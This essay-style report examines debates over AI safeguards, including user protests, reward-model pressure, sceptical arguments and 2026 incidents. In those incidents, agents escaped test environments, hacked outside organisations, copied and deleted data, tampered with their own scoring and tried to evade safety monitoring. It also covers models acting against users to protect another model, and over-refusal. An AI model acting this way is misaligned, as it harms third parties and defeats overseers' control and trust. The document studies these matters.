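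### Two protests by chatbot users

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls and began routing sensitive ChatGPT conversations to more cautious models, even when the customer had chosen a different one. The previous month, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT had validated their son's thoughts of self-harm and that this led to his suicide (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Friend or Tool?*, 2025).

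Many users were angry about the routing. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI later invited questions on Reddit about its GPT-5.1 model, the thread drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. People said the router had reacted to complaints about work and to fictional violence in games of Dungeons & Dragons. They asked why they could select a model at all if OpenAI could override the choice, and paying customers wanted to be able to switch the router off.

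Character.AI's users protested in May 2026 after the company made several changes at once. Some users had formed romantic relationships with the app's characters. Families of users who had killed themselves were suing the company, and Pennsylvania was suing it because characters on the app had claimed to be licensed medical professionals. 404 Media found hundreds of hostile posts on the app's main Reddit forum and several other forums devoted to resisting the changes or finding a replacement.

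Both protests combined objections to safeguards with other grievances.

| Type of complaint | ChatGPT | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Routing without consent, stricter filters | New filters, age checks |
| Lost or altered companions | Changes to GPT-4o, colder replies from GPT-5 | Removal of favourite models, a disliked replacement |
| Money | Paying customers unable to use the model they had chosen | Advertisements, tighter limits on free use |

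Much of the anger among Character.AI users had little to do with safety. In the most popular comment on the replacement model, a user complained that it was "way over dramatic". Removing every filter would also have left in place the advertisements and usage limits, which help pay for a service that is expensive to run.

The ChatGPT complaints are harder to separate because the warmth that GPT-4o's users missed was also part of the danger. OpenAI had admitted in April 2025 that it had made the model's personality too "sycophantic", or too eager to please. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also cites Oxford Internet Institute research in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable. When the company makes a model less flattering to fix this problem, a user may feel they have lost a friend.

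Some protesters wanted a narrower change than the angriest comments suggest. *Emotional Safety Guardrails Are Destroying Trust*, a post on OpenAI's forum, called filters on violence, dangerous instructions and the encouragement of self-harm "absolutely necessary". It argued that adults should be able to choose a warmer style after accepting responsibility for how they used it. This version of the authority claim is reasonable for an adult who is well. But the routing was for people in distress, and consent they gave when they were well offers little protection during a crisis. A teenager could also consent unless the company checked ages, and many users dislike age checks too.

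None of this shows how common the complaints are. Angry customers have more reason to post than contented ones, and nobody counts the people who noticed no change. The forum post about emotional safeguards had three likes. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's Reddit forum attracts unusually engaged and technically skilled users, whereas most ChatGPT customers never explore the model options. But such posts can identify particular false positives, such as the Dungeons & Dragons games, which a company can then test and correct.

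### How ratings can train a model to comply

Users' reactions can also change the models. Training on people's ratings usually involves a *reward model*, a separate program that learns to predict which of two answers raters will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people dislike refusals, the chatbot learns to refuse less.

Pasch's figures give an idea of the strength of this pressure. A common way to build a reward model assumes that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, *r*:

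P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Ethical refusals won 8 per cent of their comparisons and lost 51 per cent. Excluding ties, the formula puts their score about 1.85 points below that of the competing answers, since ln(51/8) ≈ 1.85. The gap is about 2.1 points for prompts that the moderation tool passed and 1.4 for those it flagged. Voters therefore penalised refusals less when the request was risky, but a chatbot trained only on their votes would still score higher by answering such requests.

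The same pressure can encourage guessing. Nahar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has low confidence about what the capital of Pennsylvania was in 1850. A user may rate a wrong answer above an admission of uncertainty, and training on that rating rewards the guess.

Developers don't have to train on raw votes alone. OpenAI's safe-completion method, for example, also scores safety. Some reward models even favor refusals. When Zheng and colleagues tested six, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, several ranked flat refusals first for malicious requests, and partial answers often came last among the forms of refusal. Two others favored full answers when a request looked harmful, whatever the user's motive. Whether training pushes a model toward or away from refusing therefore depends on whose preferences the developer uses and what it asks those raters to judge.

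Even a developer that gets the training right has commercial reasons to refuse less, because friendly, compliant chatbots keep people talking and can do better in public rankings based on votes. Ignoring user ratings would still be a mistake, because they are good evidence of refusals of harmless requests and of refusals that are needlessly rude. But the possible victims of a dangerous request don't get to rate the answer, so decisions about these requests need a separate score from people who consider those victims.

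## Is a capable AI system only a tool?

Protecting the victims of dangerous requests makes sense only if there are likely to be any. Many critics of safeguards doubt it, and their doubt often rests on the tool view. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems have no goals of their own.
2. If a system misbehaves, people can switch it off.
3. Any harm therefore comes from the people who use it.
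4. Existing law already covers those people.
5. So limits on the system itself are needless.

The first premise may be true, but it matters less than it seems. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents (models that carry out many steps on their own, such as running programs and browsing the web) had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, and the companies could have switched the agents off. The most careful sceptics accept parts of the argument but not its conclusion.

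### What AI experts believe

Experts are split over the first two premises. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale. Thirty-seven per cent agreed that future AIs would be tools without their own goals or drives, and 35 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". But 51 per cent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

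The answers formed two clusters. In the one Field calls the "controllable tool" view, people who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to trust the off-switch, think catastrophic risks were overstated and want very capable AI sooner. In the other, which treats AI as an "uncontrollable agent", people tended to expect AIs to have drives for self-preservation and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

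These clusters are only tendencies. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and many people held beliefs from both clusters. Forty-three per cent thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have thought both. Only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, yet they rejected that complaint about safety work most firmly, though there were fewer than 20 of them.

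Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from alignment research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Of those who knew it fairly well or better, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Another term was *scalable oversight*, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Here the wider gap was in trust in the off-switch, which was 15 per cent among those who knew the term and 41 per cent among those who didn't.

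Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the correlation between knowing the research and being worried can't show who is right. Worried people have more reason to read about alignment, just as believers tend to know more theology than atheists do, which doesn't settle whether God exists. A sceptic could also argue that some concern comes from not knowing practical machine learning, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about it.

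The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The ten or so safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, probably strengthened the correlation, since their job requires them to know the terms and attracts people who worry about AI. Only about one in ten of those invited took part. Field also gave people a short text about AI, and their opinions barely changed, but five minutes' reading teaches people much less than they would need to know the field.

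### The strongest sceptical case

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) catalogues the sceptics' objections more thoroughly than most sceptics have. These include claims that advanced AI is too far off to worry about, that nobody understands intelligence well enough to prepare for it and that other problems matter more. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent. The survey is a good guide to what sceptics argue, but it sorts their objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which makes it a poor guide to whether they are right.

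It does usefully distinguish denial, which dismisses the dangers altogether, from scepticism, which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. It also records one of the better objections, that AI systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail catastrophically, and people will learn from the small failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody can count on this.

According to Field, Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that the human urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine that never had to compete for survival need not have it. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sketched a system that would plan its actions to meet certain built-in objectives.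 Engineers would set some of these objectives by hand, and training could not change them.

Such a machine would have goals, so LeCun's position differs from the view that AI is only a tool. LeCun claims that people would choose the goals and could choose safe ones. That is a reasonable hope for a system built this way, but today's chatbots and agents learn their behaviour from examples and rewards, so LeCun's design gives no assurance that they are safe.

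The most developed version of the sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing but deny that capability must turn into power. Much alignment research tries to ensure that a very powerful system will act well, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the system from becoming powerful, by auditing and monitoring it, giving it only the permissions it needs and fitting automatic stops.

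Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to behave sensibly. They argue that if a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system would therefore have to perform well on small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

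Part of the essay supports complaints about refusals. An advertiser and a fraudster can send a model the same request for a persuasive email, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that limits inside a model will tend to be either too strict for honest users or useless against determined criminals. But they would move the protection elsewhere, such as to email filters and companies that screen orders for biological materials. They also want rules that make companies bear the cost of their accidents, along with reporting of failures and protection for whistleblowers. They credit model alignment with reducing harmful answers and deterring casual wrongdoers.

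They oppose *nonproliferation*, which uses measures such as licences and bans on open-weight models to limit who can get powerful AI. They think it would fail because the knowledge of how to build such AI is already widespread, and that it would do harm by concentrating AI in a few companies and taking tools away from defenders. Instead, they favour *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

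*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) keeps to this position but makes some concessions. It says AI might give attackers the upper hand for a time, which would put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. It also says restricting access "might be helpful in the short run" and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But it argues that rivals can match the leading models within months, so governments should spend those months strengthening defences. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, by the same writers, also says that "normal" was never meant to trivialise the task of adapting.

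Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about restrictions on access, so anyone who cites it against safety in general has misread them. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell points out that it doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* identifies a weak point in the essay. A technology's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't mean it will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The essay's forecast also relies on organisations to test their systems carefully and stop them when they misbehave.

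### How a system can do damage without wanting to

Developers train AI agents by rewarding finished tasks, and a limit is sometimes an obstacle to finishing. People can therefore worry about these agents without supposing that they are malicious.

Suppose that an agent earns one point for completing a task. If it stays within its limits, it succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If it works around one of them, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time, unless a monitor catches it first. The monitor does so in 10 per cent of attempts, which ends the task and costs the agent a penalty of *L* points. The average rewards are:

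staying within limits: 0.2

working around them: 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1*L* = 0.63 − 0.1*L*

Training will favour the workaround unless *L* is greater than 4.3. If the monitor catches only 1 per cent of attempts, *L* must exceed about 49. The numbers are invented and real training is messier, but the calculation doesn't involve hostility or a fear of death. A person reaching for the off-switch would be another obstacle to the agent earning its point. The first premise can therefore be true in the sense its defenders intend, since the goal came from the developer, without giving any assurance about what the agent will do.

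*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested a version of this idea. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, then put it through simulations. The model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. It also tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic sells, did not misbehave to the same degree.

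This is good evidence that bad rewards can cause such behaviour, because the researchers changed the training and compared the results. It is weaker evidence about what agents do in practice, because another AI model simulated the outside world and no company would choose to train a product solely on exercises it knew to be faulty. But some faulty exercises do get through. When Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises in April 2026 and reviewed them, it flagged more than 10 per cent for problems including broken tasks and rewards for cheating.

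OpenAI had similar trouble with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but in internal use it also did things that OpenAI's tests had not anticipated. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, connects this behavior to the model's training to persist. The persistence that lets an agent solve a hard problem can also keep it trying to get past a barrier.

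### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier without knowing who was responsible. The agents had escaped from a sealed environment where OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attacks, according to *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had trained the model that carried out most of the attacks to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work".

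Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It later found a fourth case. The models were told to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly.

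The models behaved differently once they were online. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.

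Anthropic at first regarded these cases as closer to operational failures because the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 case from various points with stronger hints that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that it tended to read evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

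They found no sign of a goal beyond the task and no attempt to hide anything. This fits an agent that treats limits as obstacles much better than it fits a machine in revolt. Other work at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the first premise. Case studies on its alignment blog include models that acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence a test. These examples illustrate possible dangers but don't show how often such behavior occurs.

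### Faulty tests and ordinary remedies

In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, Rao contrasts two readings of the OpenAI case. Some people saw an early machine civilisation, with agents that found one another, cooperated and made sacrifices for the group, while security sceptics saw badly contained software with too many privileges.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, takes the second view. In *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Khlaaf says that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomy and intent suits OpenAI because it makes the product sound powerful and the company less responsible. The Korea Times column *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) adds that a virus also does complex, coordinated things to a body without loyalty or fear.

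There are good reasons to hold this view. Both companies had switched off the usual safeguards or were testing models that were never released to customers, and Anthropic did not specify in its exercises which systems were off limits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise and broke into outside systems only after it found no way to quit. The damage was also limited, and even 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026), which argues that losing control of AI could cause a global catastrophe within ten years, grants that it was not significant.

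Ordinary engineering also seems to help. Anthropic strengthened its test environments, told outside testers to state the limits of each exercise and added a monitor that can block an action before it happens. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model, built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions.

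But faulty set-ups don't explain everything. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that the company's engineers had meant to seal. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. A rate of 30 per cent is high for a severely harmful action, although Anthropic warns that its simulation may be a poor guide to real behaviour. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

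Even if the sceptics are right about the cause, the incidents are still an argument for restraint, because the engineering remedies are themselves safeguards. A sealed test environment, a list of forbidden targets and a monitor that blocks actions all limit what a capable system can do. Khlaaf complains that OpenAI had too few of these safeguards. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which had annoyed many programmers in June, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely.

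In *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, welcomes small accidents as a chance to prepare for large ones. The title refers to the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems inevitably produce accidents that nobody foresaw. The think tank would rather build teams that can respond quickly than prohibit whole categories of experiments.

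This restates the objection about learning from small failures, and the improvements at Anthropic and OpenAI partly support it. But people can learn only from failures they hear about. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

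### Off-switches, users and the law

OpenAI could have shut the models down at any time. The think tank's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that although the agents reached other companies' networks, the models kept running on OpenAI's computers. A monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face reported the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents moving through the network and decided that the test could continue.

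So the second premise was true, but it did not help. An off-switch protects people only if somebody notices the problem, understands how serious it is and is willing to lose the work in progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expected misbehaviour to bring an immediate shutdown. OpenAI responded much as they predicted, but only after its agents had broken into another company. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off other people's copies.

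The third premise, that harm comes from users, is often right. Fraud and weapon-making require someone with bad intentions, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that a model often can't recognise such a person. In the 2026 incidents, though, the "users" were testers running an exercise, and none of them meant to harm the organisations that the agents attacked. It would be fair to blame the people who designed the tests, but that changes the premise from "harm comes from bad users" to "harm comes from anyone who runs a powerful system carelessly", and safeguards are supposed to restrain careless operators.

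Existing law covers more than some campaigners admit. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most high-risk industries, such as aviation, must meet the same safety rules whether or not they use AI. They also acknowledge that how liability law applies to AI is often unclear, and that the cause of a harm can be hard to prove. A victim first has to find out whom to sue. Hugging Face, for example, reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing that an AI company's test had caused it.

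The law also acts mostly after harm has been done. The prospect of paying damages encourages a company to take care if it could afford them and expects to get caught. This may be enough to deal with a stolen database, but not a deliberately released disease, because no company could compensate the victims. The fourth premise therefore holds best where the possible harm is modest, and there the critics have a good argument that a broad safeguard adds little.

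### Why neither view settles the matter

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Factory machines have off-switches and are subject to negligence law, but they still need guards because a blade can injure someone before anyone can turn the machine off.

Software without any goals has done serious damage. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program meant to measure the size of the internet. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a bug made it spread out of control and disable about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. Morris probably meant no harm, but he quickly lost the ability to stop the program.

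If AI systems are agents that resist or evade control, they need some restraint, but that doesn't mean any particular restraint is a good one. A filter that stops a programmer from using the word "unsafe" does nothing to contain a determined agent. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that during the attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese models instead.

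## How has the view changed what AI companies do?

AI companies listen to complaints about safeguards because customers who meet too many refusals can go elsewhere, as Hugging Face did when it switched to Chinese models. OpenAI has loosened its rules on sensitive subjects, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop developing a model that it cannot make safe. Anthropic's stated reason was that stopping alone was pointless while rivals carried on, not that its safeguards were excessive. Companies also face some pressure to keep restrictions, and OpenAI shelved a plan for erotic chat after investors objected.

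### The accelerationist case

*Accelerationism* is the belief that people should deliberately speed up technological development. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen presented it as a creed, listing what "we believe" about markets, energy and intelligence. He describes AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls it a form of murder when people die because the AI system that would have saved them doesn't exist.

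The argument about wealth has the same structure. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the value it produces. If so, a delay that costs a developer one dollar costs everyone else about 49 dollars.

Andreessen's manifesto claims that a sixty-year campaign has demoralised society under slogans including "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "existential risk", and it attacks "speech control and thought control". Technology companies also use "trust and safety" as the name of the department that moderates content. Andreessen writes that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but the manifesto still makes the employees who apply those ideas look like censors.

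Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* objects that Andreessen counts the deaths caused by delay but leaves out those caused by a lack of oversight. A fair comparison needs both, though people on each side mostly argue without numbers. As an invented example, suppose an AI system would save 100,000 lives a year. A safeguard that delayed it by a month would lead to about 8,300 deaths. If the safeguard also cut the chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 10,000 lives on average, so the delay would be worthwhile. If it cut the chance by half as much, it would save 5,000 lives on average, fewer than the delay would lose.

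Many safeguards, such as filters on bomb recipes, don't delay cures or anything else. Andreessen's argument applies much better to Fable 5's original biology classifiers, which kept researchers from using the model for drug development. 404 Media complained in 2023 that his manifesto attacked a strawman, since most people who want some oversight also like technology.

By 2026, people with this outlook were also objecting to who controls AI. In July, supporters of open-weight models published an open letter on their importance, according to *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI. In August, David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, argued that AI was "too powerful to centralize". Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the company Extropic, is the person behind Beff Jezos, the online persona that Andreessen had put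 first in a list of "patron saints". In November, Verdon signed a statement against Anthropic together with several prominent safety researchers.

### Why competition weakens safeguards

A company can have reason to weaken its safeguards even if it disagrees with Andreessen. If it adopts a stricter safeguard, it bears the whole burden in computing, engineers' time and annoyed customers, while most of the benefit goes to others, including possible victims and competitors. Competitors benefit because a disaster caused by one AI company would damage the reputation of them all.

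In an illustrative case, two companies each make a profit of 10 if both have lax safeguards. A strict safeguard costs the company that adopts it 4, but it saves each company 3 by preventing accidents that would hurt the industry, and it spares the public harm worth 10. If only one company is strict, it loses customers worth 2 to the other.

| Company A | Company B | A's profit | B's profit | Harm the public avoids |
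|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | Lax | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Strict | Lax | 7 | 15 | 10 |
| Lax | Strict | 15 | 7 | 10 |
| Strict | Strict | 12 | 12 | 20 |

Whatever B does, A makes 3 more by being lax, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore choose lax safeguards and make 10 each, although they would make 12 each if both were strict. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If *b* is a company's own share of the benefit, *c* the cost and *s* the business at stake, being strict changes its profit by:

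*b* − *c* − *s* = 3 − 4 − 2 = −3

A fine of more than 3 for lax companies would reverse the choice. So would a safeguard that cost less than 1, which is one reason the cheaper classifiers Anthropic tested in late 2025 matter.

The example assumes that the safeguard is worth having. If it mostly blocks harmless requests, the loss of customers is useful pressure on the company to fix it. Andreessen praises markets because they force a seller without buyers to change or close. But the company faces the same pressure when the safeguard is valuable, because the people it protects are often not the customers.

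OpenAI reasoned that businesses that build products on its models and restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market", according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. OpenAI sells to the same public and faces the same competitive pressure.

### OpenAI's more permissive rules

In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to embrace "intellectual freedom". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explains that a model may discuss any subject, however controversial, unless answering would do serious harm. The revised spec still forbade detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy, but it let users and developers override most of the other guidelines. OpenAI also tried to list every reason it had for wanting a model to refuse,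 which gives customers grounds to object when a refusal fits none of them.

The company said it wanted people to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. It had drawn on outside feedback, including pilot studies with about 1,000 people, though it admitted these did not yet represent the public broadly.

Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* reports speculation that OpenAI was trying to win favor with the new Trump administration, which had accused technology companies of moderating content in ways unfair to conservatives. A spokesperson denied this and cited the company's "long-held belief in open discussion". The announcement came about three weeks after Trump took office, which is consistent with the speculation. But there is also a simpler explanation, since researchers had been documenting over-refusal since 2023 and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons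 to reduce it.

Much of this change is easy to defend, whatever the motive. Frank answers about controversial subjects rarely do much harm, so by the reasoning of the earlier worked example, even a fairly accurate filter on them would do more harm than good.

Some developers went further and advertised low refusal rates, as the makers of the open-weight model Hermes 4 did in 2025. A buyer can learn little from this rate alone, as the Mistral model's results in Röttger and colleagues' test showed. A developer who wants to show that it has removed only needless restraint has to report how often its model refuses harmless requests and how often it refuses harmful ones.

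### Erotica, and the row over Grok

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. When people objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). This time, the company that sets the limits made the authority claim itself.

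Competition seemed to give OpenAI a reason to launch an adult mode for ChatGPT. TechSpot noted that OpenAI had meant to launch it in the first quarter of 2026, and contrasted ChatGPT with xAI's Grok, which was known for a "Spicy" mode and looser safeguards. But OpenAI delayed the launch twice and in March put it on hold indefinitely.

Reports differ on why OpenAI shelved erotic chats. The company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). TechSpot reported that OpenAI was concentrating on other products, the same reason it had given for closing its video app, Sora. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, attributed the decision to pressure from staff, investors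 and advisers. All three explanations may be true, but only the last explains why OpenAI would abandon a feature its chief executive had firmly defended five months earlier. In September, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained in place.

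Grok's looser limits caused the row of January 2026 over "undressed" photographs of women and children. The argument that adults should decide for themselves does not justify this use, because the people in the photographs had not consented. YouGov's British poll showed clear public opposition. The reason the tools were so permissive is less clear. xAI may have wanted customers, its owner Elon Musk may have acted on his views about free speech, or the company may have tested the tools carelessly.

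The two cases are reasons not to treat the payoff table as a forecast. OpenAI had a laxer rival but did not follow it, at least on sexual content. Investors and employees can also lose from a scandal, and they can pressure a company more directly than its users can.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the policy required Anthropic to put matching safeguards in place, or to pause if it could not do so in time. On 24 February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic released a third version that no longer promised to pause.

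Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers, looked impossible for one company to achieve.

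Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Futurism) and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor).

None of these reasons is that the safeguards were needless, but the view that safety measures hold AI back still played a part through its effect on government. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would lead to laws binding everyone, and it partly blamed the slow progress toward them on a climate that put competitiveness and growth first.

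The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent ones. They think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding, and they doubt the company would ever have paused.

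The change still matters because it alters the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong protections, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now commits to a lower level and will adopt the stronger protections if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In the illustrative table, two companies following the old rule would both start strict and stay strict, making 12 each, while two following the new rule would wait for each other and make 10 each.

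Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to favor it on balance. Their main worry had been that losing the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic did keep its existing safeguards, and it promised to make a serious effort to match any more effective protection that a competitor introduced at a similar cost. The old policy had also given it a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could have triggered very expensive measures or a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the reports.

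Heidy Khlaaf was harsher, saying that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the AI Now Institute. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic stopped promising to pause because a pause would do no good or because it would be ruinously expensive, since either reason would lead to the same decision. Four months later, Fable 5's customers found that Anthropic was still interested in safeguards.

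Anthropic also began asking for a collective version of what it had given up. In June 2026 it called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of leading AI companies, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Given the table, this is what one would expect from companies that want stricter safeguards but don't want to go first. Signing also requires little sacrifice, because a collective pause binds nobody until the others agree to it.

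### Is safety talk a business strategy?

The best-known version of the motive claim came from the White House. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *Regulatory capture* usually means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening officials into passing rules that it could easily follow but smaller rivals could not. He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

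Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the accusation, called it "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the accusation, Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which Anthropic said it had helped to propose. Amodei added that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

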